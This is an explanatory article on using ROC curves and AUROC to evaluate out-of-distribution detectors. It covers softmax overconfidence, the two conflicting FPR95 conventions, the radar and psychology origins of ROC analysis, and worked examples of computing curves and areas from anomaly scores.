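# ROC curves for judging out-of-distribution detectors

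## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how its errors are counted

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector flags inputs to a machine-learning model that look unlike the data the model learned from. It gives each input an anomaly score and flags the input if the score passes a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the OOD inputs but also flags more ordinary ones by mistake. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting, for every threshold, the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of ordinary inputs flagged. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the field's main measure of a detector's performance. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) reviewed how researchers evaluate detectors and found no paper that left it out.

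An input from the distribution that supplied the training data is *familiar*, or in-distribution. An input from any other distribution is *novel*, or out-of-distribution (OOD). *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), gives the usual reasons for telling the two apart. A diagnostic system that meets a disease absent from its training data will name some other disease, and a self-driving car in an unknown scene should hand control to a person. The survey also distinguishes OOD detection from related tasks. Anomaly detection typically learns from normal samples without class labels and looks for perceptual oddities, while an OOD detector works alongside a classifier and looks for inputs that belong to none of its labelled categories. Misclassification detection looks for wrong answers on familiar inputs.

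### Why a classifier is confident about things it has never seen

An image classification network might sort the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, into ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. If it then receives photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset, it still has to choose one of those ten classes for each photograph, although none is correct.

The reason lies in its last step. For each class *k* the network computes a raw score *z*<sub>k</sub>, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the ten logits into probabilities:

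$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{10} e^{z_j}}$$

The ten probabilities always add up to one, so the classifier cannot answer "none of these". The exponential also magnifies small differences between logits. If nine logits are 0 and the tenth is 3, the top probability is 0.69; if the tenth is 5, it is 0.94. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attributed much of the misplaced confidence they saw to the exponential's fast growth. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average top probability was 91%.

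*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that multiplying almost any input *x* by a growing number α makes a ReLU network's top softmax probability approach 1. ReLU units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, so the network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As α grows, α*x* eventually enters one region and stays there. The gap between the largest logit and each of the others then grows linearly with α, which drives the top probability towards 1. The theorem requires that no two classes have exactly the same linear part, a condition that a normally trained network would hardly ever violate.

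The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not directly cover photographs, whose pixel values are bounded. Scaling up inputs can still help find valid images that make a network overconfident. Hein and colleagues scaled up noise images by a median factor of 8.1 to make their CIFAR-10 network 99.9% confident. They then brought the images back into the valid pixel range, and the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of them. A change of architecture can prevent overconfidence on unbounded inputs. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a suitably built extra class comes to dominate the original ones far from the training data.

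House numbers are ordinary photographs, and the network is more likely overconfident on them because standard training includes no images on which it should be uncertain. Hein and colleagues tested something close to this. They added noise images to the training set and trained the network to spread its probability evenly over the ten classes on them. Its average top probability on house numbers fell from 0.800 to 0.327, while its error on CIFAR-10 stayed at 8.87%. But on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like those of CIFAR-10, the average barely moved, from 0.764 to 0.761. Better training therefore does not remove the need for a detector, and Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) still treat the overconfidence of modern networks as the problem to solve in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

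### A score, a threshold, an alarm

A probability of 0.800 is far too high for a picture that belongs to no class, but it is lower than the 0.949 that the same network, trained in the standard way, averaged on CIFAR-10's test images. Hendrycks and Gimpel built their detector on this difference. The top probability is a poor measure of confidence by itself, but it tends to be lower for novel inputs than for familiar ones, which is all a detector needs.

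Their score is the *maximum softmax probability*. With its sign reversed, so that a higher value means a more novel input, it reads

$$s(x) = -\max_k p_k(x)$$

and the detector raises an alarm when *s*(*x*) is above the threshold *t*. With ten classes the score runs from −1 (complete certainty) to −0.1 (all classes equally likely). Set *t* at −0.8, and an image with a top probability of 0.97 scores −0.97 and passes in silence, while an image with a top probability of 0.62 scores −0.62 and sets off the alarm. Other detectors replace the formula for *s* and keep the rest.

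Because the score is the network's own confidence, it has two weaknesses. It fails when the network is confidently wrong about a novel input. Hein and colleagues adjusted noise images step by step to raise the network's confidence. These images reached an average top probability of 1.000, higher than real CIFAR-10 photographs, so a detector using this score ranks them as the most familiar inputs. The score also drops for familiar inputs that are hard to classify. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, the CIFAR-10 photographs that their network misclassified had an average top probability of 80%, about the same as Hein and colleagues' network gave to house numbers. An alarm on such a photograph may be useful, but it counts as a mistake because the photograph is familiar.

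### The four outcomes

An input is either novel or familiar, and the detector either raises an alarm or stays silent. That makes four outcomes. Suppose a tester runs the detector on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and 200 house numbers, with the threshold set so that it flags 5% of the photographs. Hein and colleagues measured what happens to the house numbers at that setting: 78.3% of them pass as familiar. In whole images the result is this:

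| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Novel** (house numbers) | 43 caught (true positives) | 157 missed (false negatives) | 200 |
| **Familiar** (CIFAR-10 photographs) | 50 false alarms (false positives) | 950 passed (true negatives) | 1,000 |

Three rates come from the rows of the table:

- The **detection rate**, or true positive rate (TPR), is the share of novel inputs that the detector flags: 43 of 200, or 21.5%.
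- The **miss rate** is the share of novel inputs that it does not flag: 157 of 200, or 78.5%. It is always one minus the detection rate.
- The **false alarm rate**, or false positive rate (FPR), is the share of familiar inputs that it flags: 50 of 1,000, or 5%.

A fourth quantity, **prevalence**, is the share of all inputs that are novel, here 200 of 1,200, or 16.7%. In a test, the tester chooses it. With 2,000 house numbers instead of 200, prevalence would be 67%, but the three rates would stay the same apart from sampling noise, because each is calculated from novel inputs alone or familiar inputs alone. In use, prevalence depends on the inputs the detector happens to receive, and it is often unknown.

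Accuracy is a bad guide because it combines the two rows of the table. The detector in the table classifies 993 of 1,200 inputs correctly, or 82.8%. A detector that never raises an alarm would be useless, yet it would score higher, at 83.3%, because it would be right on all 1,000 photographs and wrong only on the 200 house numbers. Hendrycks and Gimpel gave this problem as their reason for using the ROC curve.

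The miss rate in the table is also surprising because this case should be easy. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, lists house numbers among the novel inputs that differ most from CIFAR-10 in content and low-level image statistics.

### Which class is positive

The table treats novel inputs as the positive class because they are what the detector is meant to find. Much of the literature does the opposite. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), who introduced the detector ODIN in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, counted familiar images as positive and novel ones as negative. Under their convention, a "true positive" is a familiar image that the detector accepts, and a "false positive" is a novel image that it accepts, which is a miss. OpenOOD v1.5, like the table, counts novel inputs as positive.

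Hendrycks and Gimpel have been cited as an example of both conventions. Zhang and colleagues cite them for treating novel inputs as positive, while Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list them among the papers that treat familiar inputs as positive. Both readings have support, because Hendrycks and Gimpel called the familiar images positive when describing their experiments but also reported results with the roles swapped, for which they multiplied the scores by −1. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that the OpenOOD benchmark counted familiar inputs as positive in its first version, before it switched. *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection* (2023) still described the familiar-as-positive version as the conventional one. Papers also differ on the direction of the score. As recently as November 2026, *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang and Xiao, 2026) used a score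 in which larger values mean stronger evidence that an input is familiar.

For the area under the ROC curve the choice makes no difference, provided the sign of the score changes along with it. It does matter for the figure that papers most often print beside that area, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, usually shortened to FPR95 or FPR@95. The same label covers two different measurements:

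| | Familiar inputs positive (ODIN) | Novel inputs positive (OpenOOD v1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| TPR of 95% means | 95% of familiar inputs pass, so 5% are false alarms | the detector flags 95% of novel inputs, so 5% are misses |
| FPR is then | the share of novel inputs that pass | the share of familiar inputs that it flags |
| FPR95 is | **the miss rate at 5% false alarms** | **the false alarm rate at 5% misses** |

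The 78.3% from Hein and colleagues is a miss rate at a 5% false alarm rate. *DAVIS* (2026) lists an FPR95 of 60.39% for the maximum softmax probability on the same two datasets, but with a different network. The column heading alone does not show whether this is a miss rate or a false alarm rate. In a test with 1,000 photographs and 200 house numbers, a miss rate of 60.39% would mean that the detector misses 121 house numbers and flags 50 photographs, while a false alarm rate of 60.39% would mean that it misses only 10 house numbers but flags 604 photographs.

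### How far apart the two figures can be

A made-up set of 40 scores is enough to distinguish them. The scores come from 20 familiar and 20 novel inputs, so each input is 5% of its group. The rows are ordered from the most novel-looking score to the most familiar-looking.

| Anomaly score | Familiar inputs | Novel inputs |
|---|---|---|
| −0.35 | 1 | 0 |
| −0.40 | 0 | 2 |
| −0.45 | 2 | 0 |
| −0.60 | 0 | 17 |
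| −0.95 | 17 | 0 |
| −0.99 | 0 | 1 |

To hold the false-alarm rate at 5%, the detector can flag only one familiar input, so the threshold must lie between −0.45 and −0.40. Only two novel inputs score above it. The detector misses the other 18, so its miss rate at 5% false alarms is 90%.

To keep the miss rate at 5%, the detector can miss only one of the 20 novel inputs. Lowering the threshold to −0.8 achieves this, but the detector then flags three of the 20 familiar inputs, so its false alarm rate at 5% misses is 15%.

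So from the same scores, a paper that follows ODIN would report an FPR95 of 90% for this detector, and a paper that follows OpenOOD v1.5 would report 15%. Three odd familiar inputs near the top of the list cause the whole gap. They raise the ODIN figure because allowing only one false alarm forces the threshold above two of them, but they add only three false alarms to the OpenOOD figure. A few novel inputs that look very familiar would have the opposite effect. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated scores for a less extreme case, where the false alarm rate at 5% misses was 46.34% and the miss rate at 5% false alarms was 80.14%. They warned that reporting only one of the two can mislead.

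A random score with no connection to the input gets 95% on either version of FPR95, apart from chance, because any threshold flags the same share of novel inputs as of familiar ones. At 5% false alarms, the detector catches 5% of the novel inputs and misses 95%. At 5% misses, it flags 95% of the novel inputs and also 95% of the familiar ones. The 78.3% for house numbers is therefore less than 17 percentage points better than guessing. A score can also do worse than guessing. On the noise images that Hein and colleagues had adjusted to raise confidence, the miss rate at 5% false alarms was 100%.

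From here on, novel inputs are the positive class, and a higher score means a more novel input. "Detection rate" always refers to novel inputs and "false alarm rate" to familiar ones. We convert results from papers that use the opposite convention. Whenever we mention an FPR95, we also state which error it measures.

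## Where ROC curves came from

The ROC curve comes from radar engineering, as do the terms "detection" and "false alarm". The usual account dates it to the Second World War. *Interrelationships Among Sensitivity, Precision, Accuracy, Specificity and Predictive Values in Bioassays*, a 2025 paper on blood tests for cancer, gives this account, in which the curves first measured how well radar operators told enemy aircraft from noise such as a flock of birds. Krupinski (2017), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis*, puts the origin in the early 1950s, which the documents better support.

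### The wartime story

Some writers cite a 1947 report by J. I. Marcum for the wartime origin of ROC curves. Marcum calculated the probability that a pulsed radar would detect a target at a given range, and included the average time between false alarms as a variable. The report therefore covers both detections and false alarms, but none of its graphs plots one against the other as an ROC curve does, according to Huijzer.xyz's *The history of the ROC curve* (2024), a blog post that follows the citations back to their sources.

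Other radar work of the period comes close in the same way. *Threshold Signals* (Lawson and Uhlenbeck, 1950), a volume in MIT's series on its wartime radar research, includes a "betting curve", which plots the percentage of successes against signal strength. Kaplan and Fall (1951) calculated the probabilities of detections and of false echoes, but most of their graphs have the signal-to-noise ratio on one axis. Such graphs show how detection improves as the echo gets stronger, whereas an ROC curve keeps the signal fixed and varies how readily the observer reports one.

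That second kind of graph appeared in two countries in 1953. In Britain, P. M. Woodward's book on radar plotted the probability of a false alarm against the probability of missing a signal, which is an ROC curve turned upside down. In the United States, Wesley Peterson and Theodore Birdsall discussed the "receiver operating characteristic" in a technical report in June, and their colleague W. C. Fox defined it at length that year. Peterson and Birdsall belonged to the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, where signal detection theory began (Acoustics Today, 2021).

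Wartime radar operators seem to have worked without ROC curves. At Chain Home, the British radar network that began operating in 1938, they watched a line of light on a cathode-ray tube and judged by eye whether a blip was an aircraft. Experienced operators could track echoes weaker than the noise, probably by recognising patterns in it.

The earliest known ROC curves date from eight years after the war, though an unpublished wartime curve may still exist. Dilip Sarwate, a retired professor of electrical engineering whom Huijzer.xyz cites, holds that the idea dates from the war, but the earliest reference Sarwate knows is Woodward's book. For now, people repeat the wartime story without documentary evidence.

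### What the name means

Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) brought the Michigan work to a wider readership in *The theory of signal detectability*. They considered an observer who receives a varying voltage for a fixed time and must decide whether it came from noise alone or from a signal plus noise. They showed that the best receiver computes a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observed voltage is if a signal is present than if there is only noise. The observer chooses an "operating level" and reports a signal whenever the receiver's output exceeds it. Each level has a probability of detection and a probability of a false alarm, and the ROC curve is the graph of these pairs.

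The "receiver" in the name is therefore a piece of equipment, although popular accounts often describe it as a person, the "receiver operator". "Operating characteristic" was already a term in factory quality control. An inspector who accepts or rejects a whole batch after testing a sample from it will sometimes decide wrongly. The operating characteristic curve of the sampling plan shows the probability of accepting a batch for every possible share of defective items. In an out-of-distribution detector, the anomaly score corresponds to the Michigan receiver's output and the threshold to its operating level.

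The statistics behind ROC curves go back to 1933, when Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out how to test one hypothesis against another when either decision may be wrong. They fixed the probability of rejecting the first hypothesis when it is true, which statisticians call the *size* of the test. They then proved that a likelihood ratio test has the greatest *power*, the probability of rejecting that hypothesis when the other one is true. The CBU statistics Wiki's *SignalDetectionTheory* points out that if the first hypothesis is "noise only", size is the false alarm rate and power is the detection rate. An ROC curve therefore plots power against size.

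Neyman and Pearson's method starts from one chosen size, or false alarm rate, whereas Peterson and colleagues left that choice open. By 1954 the literature contained several definitions of the ideal observer, including one named after Neyman and Pearson, and the same likelihood-ratio receiver satisfied all of them. Only the operating level remained to be chosen, and it depends on the false alarm rate the user can tolerate, how probable a signal is beforehand and how much each kind of error matters. With the whole curve, an engineer can evaluate the receiver before anyone has settled those questions.

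ROC curves also contain the information in the older radar graphs. A stronger signal gives a higher ROC curve, so a range of signal strengths gives a family of curves. Reading the detection rate off each curve at the same false alarm rate shows how detection improves with signal strength.

### Sensitivity and willingness to say yes

Psychologists were the first to use the curve outside engineering. Wilson Tanner, a psychologist, saw that the Michigan theory already described experiments in psychophysics, which measure how faint a tone or light a person can detect. Tanner (1961), in *Implications of Psychophysical Data*, later wrote that the theory dealt with "exactly the problem" that the person in the experiment faces, which is to decide which of two conditions produced an input. Tanner and John Swets applied the theory to human vision in 1954. Swets and David Green extended it to the senses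 in general, especially hearing, and their 1966 textbook *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* became the standard account.

The theory solved an old difficulty. A listener who reports many faint tones may have good hearing, or may simply say yes a lot. Suppose that half the trials in an experiment contain a tone and half are silent. On silent trials the strength of the listener's sensation varies around 0, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. On trials with a tone it varies in the same way around 2. Three listeners have identical hearing, but each requires a different strength of sensation before saying yes:

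| Says yes above | Tones detected | False alarms | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2% | 74% |
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| 0 | 98% | 50% | 74% |

One listener looks better than the other two when judged by the share of correct answers, but all three lie on the same ROC curve, because the curve depends only on the shapes of the two distributions and how far apart they are. Better hearing would raise the curve, while saying yes more readily only moves a listener along it. Acoustics Today illustrates this with a conservative and a liberal observer as two points on one curve. For an out-of-distribution detector, the score formula and the test inputs determine the curve, and the threshold determines the detector's position on it.

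### Radiologists who disagreed

A failed comparison of X-ray techniques led medical researchers to ROC curves. Soon after the war, researchers tried to find out which of four techniques was best for tuberculosis screening. According to Krupinski, they couldn't tell because the radiologists who read the images disagreed so much, both with one another and with their own earlier readings. Until then, the profession had assumed that everyone would see the same thing in the same image.

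*Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* describes how, in 1960, the radiologist Lee Lusted examined the relationship between false positives and false negatives across several studies of chest X-ray reading. If readers who miss fewer cases also raise more false alarms, part of their disagreement may come from different thresholds rather than different skill. In a 1971 article in *Science*, Lusted made the broader case for using signal detection theory in medical decisions.

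Doctors can have good reasons for their thresholds. In one of Krupinski's examples, a radiologist reading a chest scan may choose not to report a spot smaller than 5 millimetres, because a biopsy could puncture the lung. A radiologist reading a mammogram can report small lesions more freely, since a biopsy there is easier and carries no such risk. Detection rates alone would make the second radiologist look more skilled.

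Radiologists also had a practical way to get a whole curve from one set of readings. The reader rates each image, for example on a six-point scale from "definitely absent" to "definitely present", instead of answering yes or no. The analyst then treats each boundary between neighbouring ratings as a threshold, which gives five points on the curve. The same method works for a detector that outputs an anomaly score, with a much finer scale.

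By the late 1970s, ROC analysis was spreading through radiology. *Use of signal detection theory in examining the results* (McNeil, Weber and Harrison, 1977) applied it to X-ray images of the lymphatic system in patients with Hodgkin's disease. *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation* (Metz, 1979) argued for it by describing the limits of plain accuracy and of detection and false alarm rates measured at only one threshold.

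Comparing two whole curves by eye is awkward, but the area under each curve reduces it to a single number. In 1982, Hanley and McNeil's *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* interpreted this area as the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen patient without it. The paper also showed that the Wilcoxon statistic estimates this probability. Statisticians had studied that statistic thoroughly as a way to compare two groups by rank, so radiologists could use existing results to judge how precise a measured area was.

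### One measure for many fields

Swets spent much of the 1980s arguing that other fields should adopt the curve too. Swets maintained that every method of scoring yes-or-no decisions, even one that looks free of theory, implies some model of how the decisions are made, and that the ROC curve is the standard for judging which scoring methods are valid.

The three listeners show how such a test works. With equally many tones and silences, the share of correct answers is

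$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1 + \text{detection rate} - \text{false alarm rate}}{2}$$

Accuracy therefore stays constant only while the difference between the two rates stays constant, which is along a 45-degree line on an ROC graph. Accuracy would measure observers' sensitivity correctly if they moved along such a line as they became more willing to say yes. The listeners' curve is bowed, so their accuracy rises from 74% to 84% and falls back although their hearing does not change.

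In *Measuring the Accuracy of Diagnostic Systems*, published in *Science* in 1988, Swets used the area under the ROC curve to compare the accuracy of medical imaging, weather forecasting, materials testing and polygraph lie detection on one scale. Swets preferred to expand ROC as "relative operating characteristic" instead of "receiver operating characteristic", which refers to radio equipment.

In machine learning, Andrew Bradley (1997) compared six learning algorithms on six sets of medical data and recommended using the area under the ROC curve instead of accuracy. Foster Provost, Tom Fawcett and Ron Kohavi (1998) objected to the usual practice of ranking algorithms by accuracy on benchmark data. Ranking them this way means assuming that the classes will be as common in use as in the benchmark, and that both kinds of error are equally serious. Neither assumption is safe when nobody has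 decided where the classifier will be used.

### The choice for out-of-distribution detection

Hendrycks and Gimpel carried this argument over to out-of-distribution detection in 2016, citing Provost and colleagues for the weakness of accuracy when the classes are unequal in size. Accuracy also depends on a threshold, and the right threshold depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Researchers who compare scoring formulas on public datasets have no particular user to make that judgment. Hendrycks and Gimpel adopted the area under the ROC curve because it needs no threshold. They called it "not ideal" when one class is far more common than the other, so they added a second measure based on precision, the share of alarms that are correct.

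Hendrycks and Gimpel's influence on later practice was deliberate. They listed the choice of standard tasks and measures among their paper's contributions, and they tested the maximum softmax probability on images, text and speech. AUROC provided the common scale that Swets wanted, which made the results easy to compare. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 reached an AUROC of 95% against photographs of scenes, while a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text reached only 61% against weblogs, which have a similar style. Hendrycks and Gimpel checked that their areas differed from chance with the Wilcoxon test, whose statistic Hanley and McNeil had linked to the area under the curve 34 years earlier.

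In the radar theory, ROC curves could be calculated from formulas, but this part did not carry over. Peterson and colleagues assumed Gaussian noise and derived the detection and false alarm probabilities in seven cases. In some of these, the observer did not know when the signal would start or what its frequency was, but its general form was still known, so Peterson and colleagues could work out how much the uncertainty hurt detection. Even then, the theory requires a probability density over all the numbers needed to describe the received input, as Rudnick observed in *Detection in Non-Gaussian Background*. For Gaussian noise, engineers can build that density from quantities they can measure, such as the noise's power.

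Novel inputs do not share one known distribution, so nobody can write down such a density for them. Researchers instead pick a dataset to stand in for novel inputs and count how many of its inputs the detector flags. The curve depends on which dataset they pick. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, the same classifier of handwritten digits reached an AUROC of 99% when the novel inputs were uniform random noise and 85% when they were letters in printed typefaces.

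## How to build an ROC curve from anomaly scores

Drawing the curve requires two lists of anomaly scores, one from familiar inputs and one from novel inputs. The familiar inputs must be held out from the training of both the model and the detector.

### From scores to points

1. Run the detector on both groups and label each score as familiar or novel.
2. Sort all the scores together from highest to lowest.
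3. Start with the threshold above the highest score. The detector flags nothing, so both rates are 0.
4. Lower the threshold past one distinct score at a time. Inputs with the same score cross it together. After each step, record the false alarm rate and the detection rate.
5. Stop when the detector flags everything and both rates are 1. Plot the points, with the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis, and join neighbours with straight lines.

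Suppose six familiar inputs score 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.70, and four novel inputs score 0.40, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. The procedure gives ten points:

| Threshold just below | Familiar flagged | Novel flagged | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (above all scores) | 0 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 3 | 0.167 | 0.75 |
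| 0.50 | 2 | 3 | 0.333 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | 2 | 4 | 0.333 | 1 |
| 0.35 | 3 | 4 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 4 | 4 | 0.667 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 5 | 4 | 0.833 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Each novel input moves the curve up by a quarter, and each familiar input moves it right by a sixth. One novel input and one familiar input both score 0.70, so the curve moves diagonally from (0, 0.50) to (0.167, 0.75).

A program that handles tied inputs one by one will draw a corner there instead, and the corner's position depends on the order of the inputs in the file. *ppAURORA* (2021), a paper on computing the area without exposing private data, illustrates this problem with an extreme case in which ten inputs, five from each class, all have the same score. The one-by-one method gives an area of 1 if the novel inputs come first and 0 if they come last. The correct area is 0.5, since the score does not distinguish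 between any of the inputs.

Gneiting and Vogel (2018) point out in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* that a detector can reach any point on one of the straight lines by choosing at random between the settings at the line's two ends. In the example, it could flag every score above 0.70 and toss a coin for scores of exactly 0.70. On average it would then catch 62.5% of the novel inputs at a false alarm rate of 8.3%, which is the middle of the sloping line.

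### The area, calculated twice

The first way to find the area is to cut it into vertical strips. Between two neighbouring points the strip is a trapezoid, whose area is its width times the average of its two heights. Only three stretches of the example have any width:

$$\frac{1}{6}\cdot\frac{0.50+0.75}{2}+\frac{1}{6}\cdot 0.75+\frac{4}{6}\cdot 1 = 0.104+0.125+0.667=0.896$$

The second way works without a curve. It pairs every novel input with every familiar input, which gives 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. Each pair gets 1 point if the novel input has the higher score, half a point if the scores are tied, and 0 otherwise.

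| Novel score | vs 0.70 | vs 0.50 | vs 0.35 | vs 0.30 | vs 0.20 | vs 0.10 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.40** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| **0.70** | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.5 |
| **0.80** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| **0.90** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The total is 21.5 points, and 21.5/24 is again 0.896.

The two methods agree because the table has the same layout as the ROC graph. Each row represents one novel input and takes up a quarter of the graph's height, and each column represents one familiar input and takes up a sixth of its width. The curve starts at the bottom left corner and climbs past the rows for 0.90 and 0.80. It then crosses the tied cell diagonally, runs along the top of the next cell, climbs past the row for 0.40 and follows the top edge to the right. All the cells with a 1 lie below the curve, both cells with a 0 lie above it, and the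 tied cell is split in half. Adding up the points therefore gives the area under the curve, measured in cells.

The same argument works for any number of inputs and any pattern of ties. If three novel and five familiar inputs share a score, they fill a block of 15 cells, which the sloping line cuts exactly in half. *Empirical AUC*, a chapter of an online textbook on ROC analysis, gives a formal proof adapted from Bamber's work of 1975. It slices the area horizontally, with one slice for each possible score. The height of a slice is the share of novel inputs with that score. Its average width is the share of familiar inputs with a lower score, plus half the share with the same score. Adding up the slices gives

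$$\text{AUROC}=P(\text{novel}>\text{familiar})+\tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{novel}=\text{familiar})$$

where the probabilities refer to the scores of one novel and one familiar input picked at random. The half point amounts to settling each tie with a coin toss.

The total of 21.5 is the Mann-Whitney statistic. Dividing it by the number of pairs gives what Hanley and McNeil call the Wilcoxon statistic. They checked that pair counting agrees with the trapezoid calculation of the area under the ROC curve, using one reader's ratings of brain scans from 109 patients on a five-point scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. Both methods gave 0.893.

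With 10,000 inputs in each group there are 100 million pairs, so software usually uses ranks instead of comparing every pair. It ranks all the scores from lowest to highest, gives tied scores their average rank, and adds up the ranks of the *m* novel inputs. It then subtracts *m*(*m* + 1)/2, the smallest possible sum of *m* ranks, to get the Mann-Whitney statistic. In the example, the novel inputs have ranks 5, 7.5, 9 and 10, which add up to 31.5. Subtracting 10 gives 21.5.

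### Rescaling the scores

The ROC curve, like pair counting, depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring all ten scores in the example turns 0.70 into 0.49 and 0.40 into 0.16 but keeps their order, so each step flags the same inputs. More generally, if *T* is a strictly increasing function, then *s*(*x*) is above *t* exactly when *T*(*s*(*x*)) is above *T*(*t*). The curve therefore stays the same, and changing the threshold from *t* to *T*(*t*) flags the same inputs. *A Bipartite Ranking Approach to the Two-Sample Problem* (2023) lists this invariance among the basic properties of ROC curves.

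An ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores, so you can plot two detectors on the same graph even if one produces probabilities and the other produces distances in the thousands. For the same reason, a good curve is no evidence that the scores are meaningful as numbers. A detector that gives every familiar input a score between 0.9990 and 0.9991, and every novel input a score between 0.9992 and 0.9993, has a perfect curve.

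Gneiting and Vogel prove that the curve leaves out only the prevalence and the overall distribution of scores across both groups. With these and the curve, you can work out the distribution of scores in each group.

The function must be *strictly* increasing. If it is flat anywhere, as when a program caps scores at a maximum, it creates new ties.

### The diagonal and below

Apart from chance, the curve of a random score follows the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and its area is 0.5.

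A curve below the diagonal means that familiar inputs tend to get higher scores than unfamiliar ones. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, attribute areas below 0.5 in psychology experiments to sampling error or to people answering "yes" when they mean "no". The equivalent mistake in a detector is giving the scores the wrong sign. Changing the sign of every score rotates the curve 180° about the centre of the graph, so an area of *A* becomes 1 − *A*. In the example, this would give an area of 2.5/24, or 0.104.

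A detector can also fall below the diagonal with the correct sign, because it gives some novel inputs lower anomaly scores than inputs from the training classes. One example is the noise images that Hein and colleagues adjusted to raise a network's confidence. Reversing the sign would improve the curve for those images but worsen it for ordinary novel ones. A tester can usually distinguish a wrong sign from a real weakness by trying several novel datasets. The sign is probably wrong if the area is far below 0.5 on all of them, including inputs that should be easy, such as random noise. If the area is below 0.5 on only one dataset, the detector probably has a real weakness.

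### A model with two bell curves

The simplest model of a detector assumes that the scores in each group follow a normal distribution and that both groups have the same spread. Measure scores in standard deviations from the familiar mean. Familiar scores then have mean 0, novel scores have mean *d*′ (pronounced "d prime"), and both have a standard deviation of 1. For a threshold at *z*,

$$\text{false alarm rate}=\Phi(-z),\qquad \text{detection rate}=\Phi(d'-z)$$

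where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. Stanislaw and Todorov work through the case of *d*′ = 2 with the threshold at 0.5. The false alarm rate is Φ(−0.5) = 30.85%, and the detection rate is Φ(1.5) = 93.32%. The three listeners with identical hearing, who said yes above 2, 1 and 0, are other points on this same curve.

The area follows from pair counting. The difference between a random novel score and a random familiar score is also normal, with mean *d*′ and variance 1 + 1 = 2. The novel score is the higher one when this difference is above zero, so

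$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

For *d*′ values of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the formula gives areas of 0.50, 0.76, 0.92 and 0.98. It can also convert an area back into a *d*′. Two bell curves about 1.8 standard deviations apart would produce the area of 0.896 in the worked example.

Real scores seldom fit this model well. The maximum softmax probability, for instance, piles up near 1 and has a long tail of lower values. This skew alone would not matter, since some increasing function might turn both groups into bell curves without changing the ROC curve. The assumption that the two groups have equal spread is harder to defend, and Stanislaw and Todorov call it particularly suspect even in psychology. The model helps explain the curve, but a tester who has the scores should draw the curve from them.

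### What the slope means

Lower the threshold by a tiny amount from *t*. The detection rate rises in proportion to the density of novel scores at *t*, and the false alarm rate rises in proportion to the density of familiar scores there. The slope of the curve is the ratio of the two:

$$\text{slope at } t=\frac{f_{\text{novel}}(t)}{f_{\text{familiar}}(t)}$$

The slope of the curve at a score *t* is the likelihood ratio of that score, or how many times more common it is among novel inputs than among familiar ones. In the example, one of the four novel inputs and one of the six familiar ones have a score of 0.70, so the sloping line has a slope of (1/4)/(1/6) = 1.5. The curve is vertical at scores that only novel inputs have and flat at scores that only familiar inputs have.

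In the model with two equal bell curves, the slope of the ROC curve at threshold *z* is exp(*d*′*z* − *d*′²/2). For *d*′ = 2, the slope is 0.37 at a threshold of 0.5 and 1 at a threshold of 1. The listener with the most correct answers used the threshold of 1. When tones and silences are equally common, lowering the threshold increases the number of correct answers as long as the slope is above 1, because it then adds more detections than false alarms.

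The slope in this model rises steadily with the score, so the curve is *concave*, bending smoothly from steep to flat. Gneiting and Vogel prove that a curve is concave exactly when a higher score never means a lower probability that the input is novel. A dent in the curve therefore means the score puts some inputs in the wrong order.

### Dents and the convex hull

The curve in the worked example has a dent at (0.333, 0.75), because the familiar input at 0.50 outranks the novel one at 0.40. The *convex hull* of the curve follows the path of a string stretched over the top, so it skips the dent and runs straight from (0, 0.50) to (0.333, 1). The area under the hull is 22/24, or 0.917.

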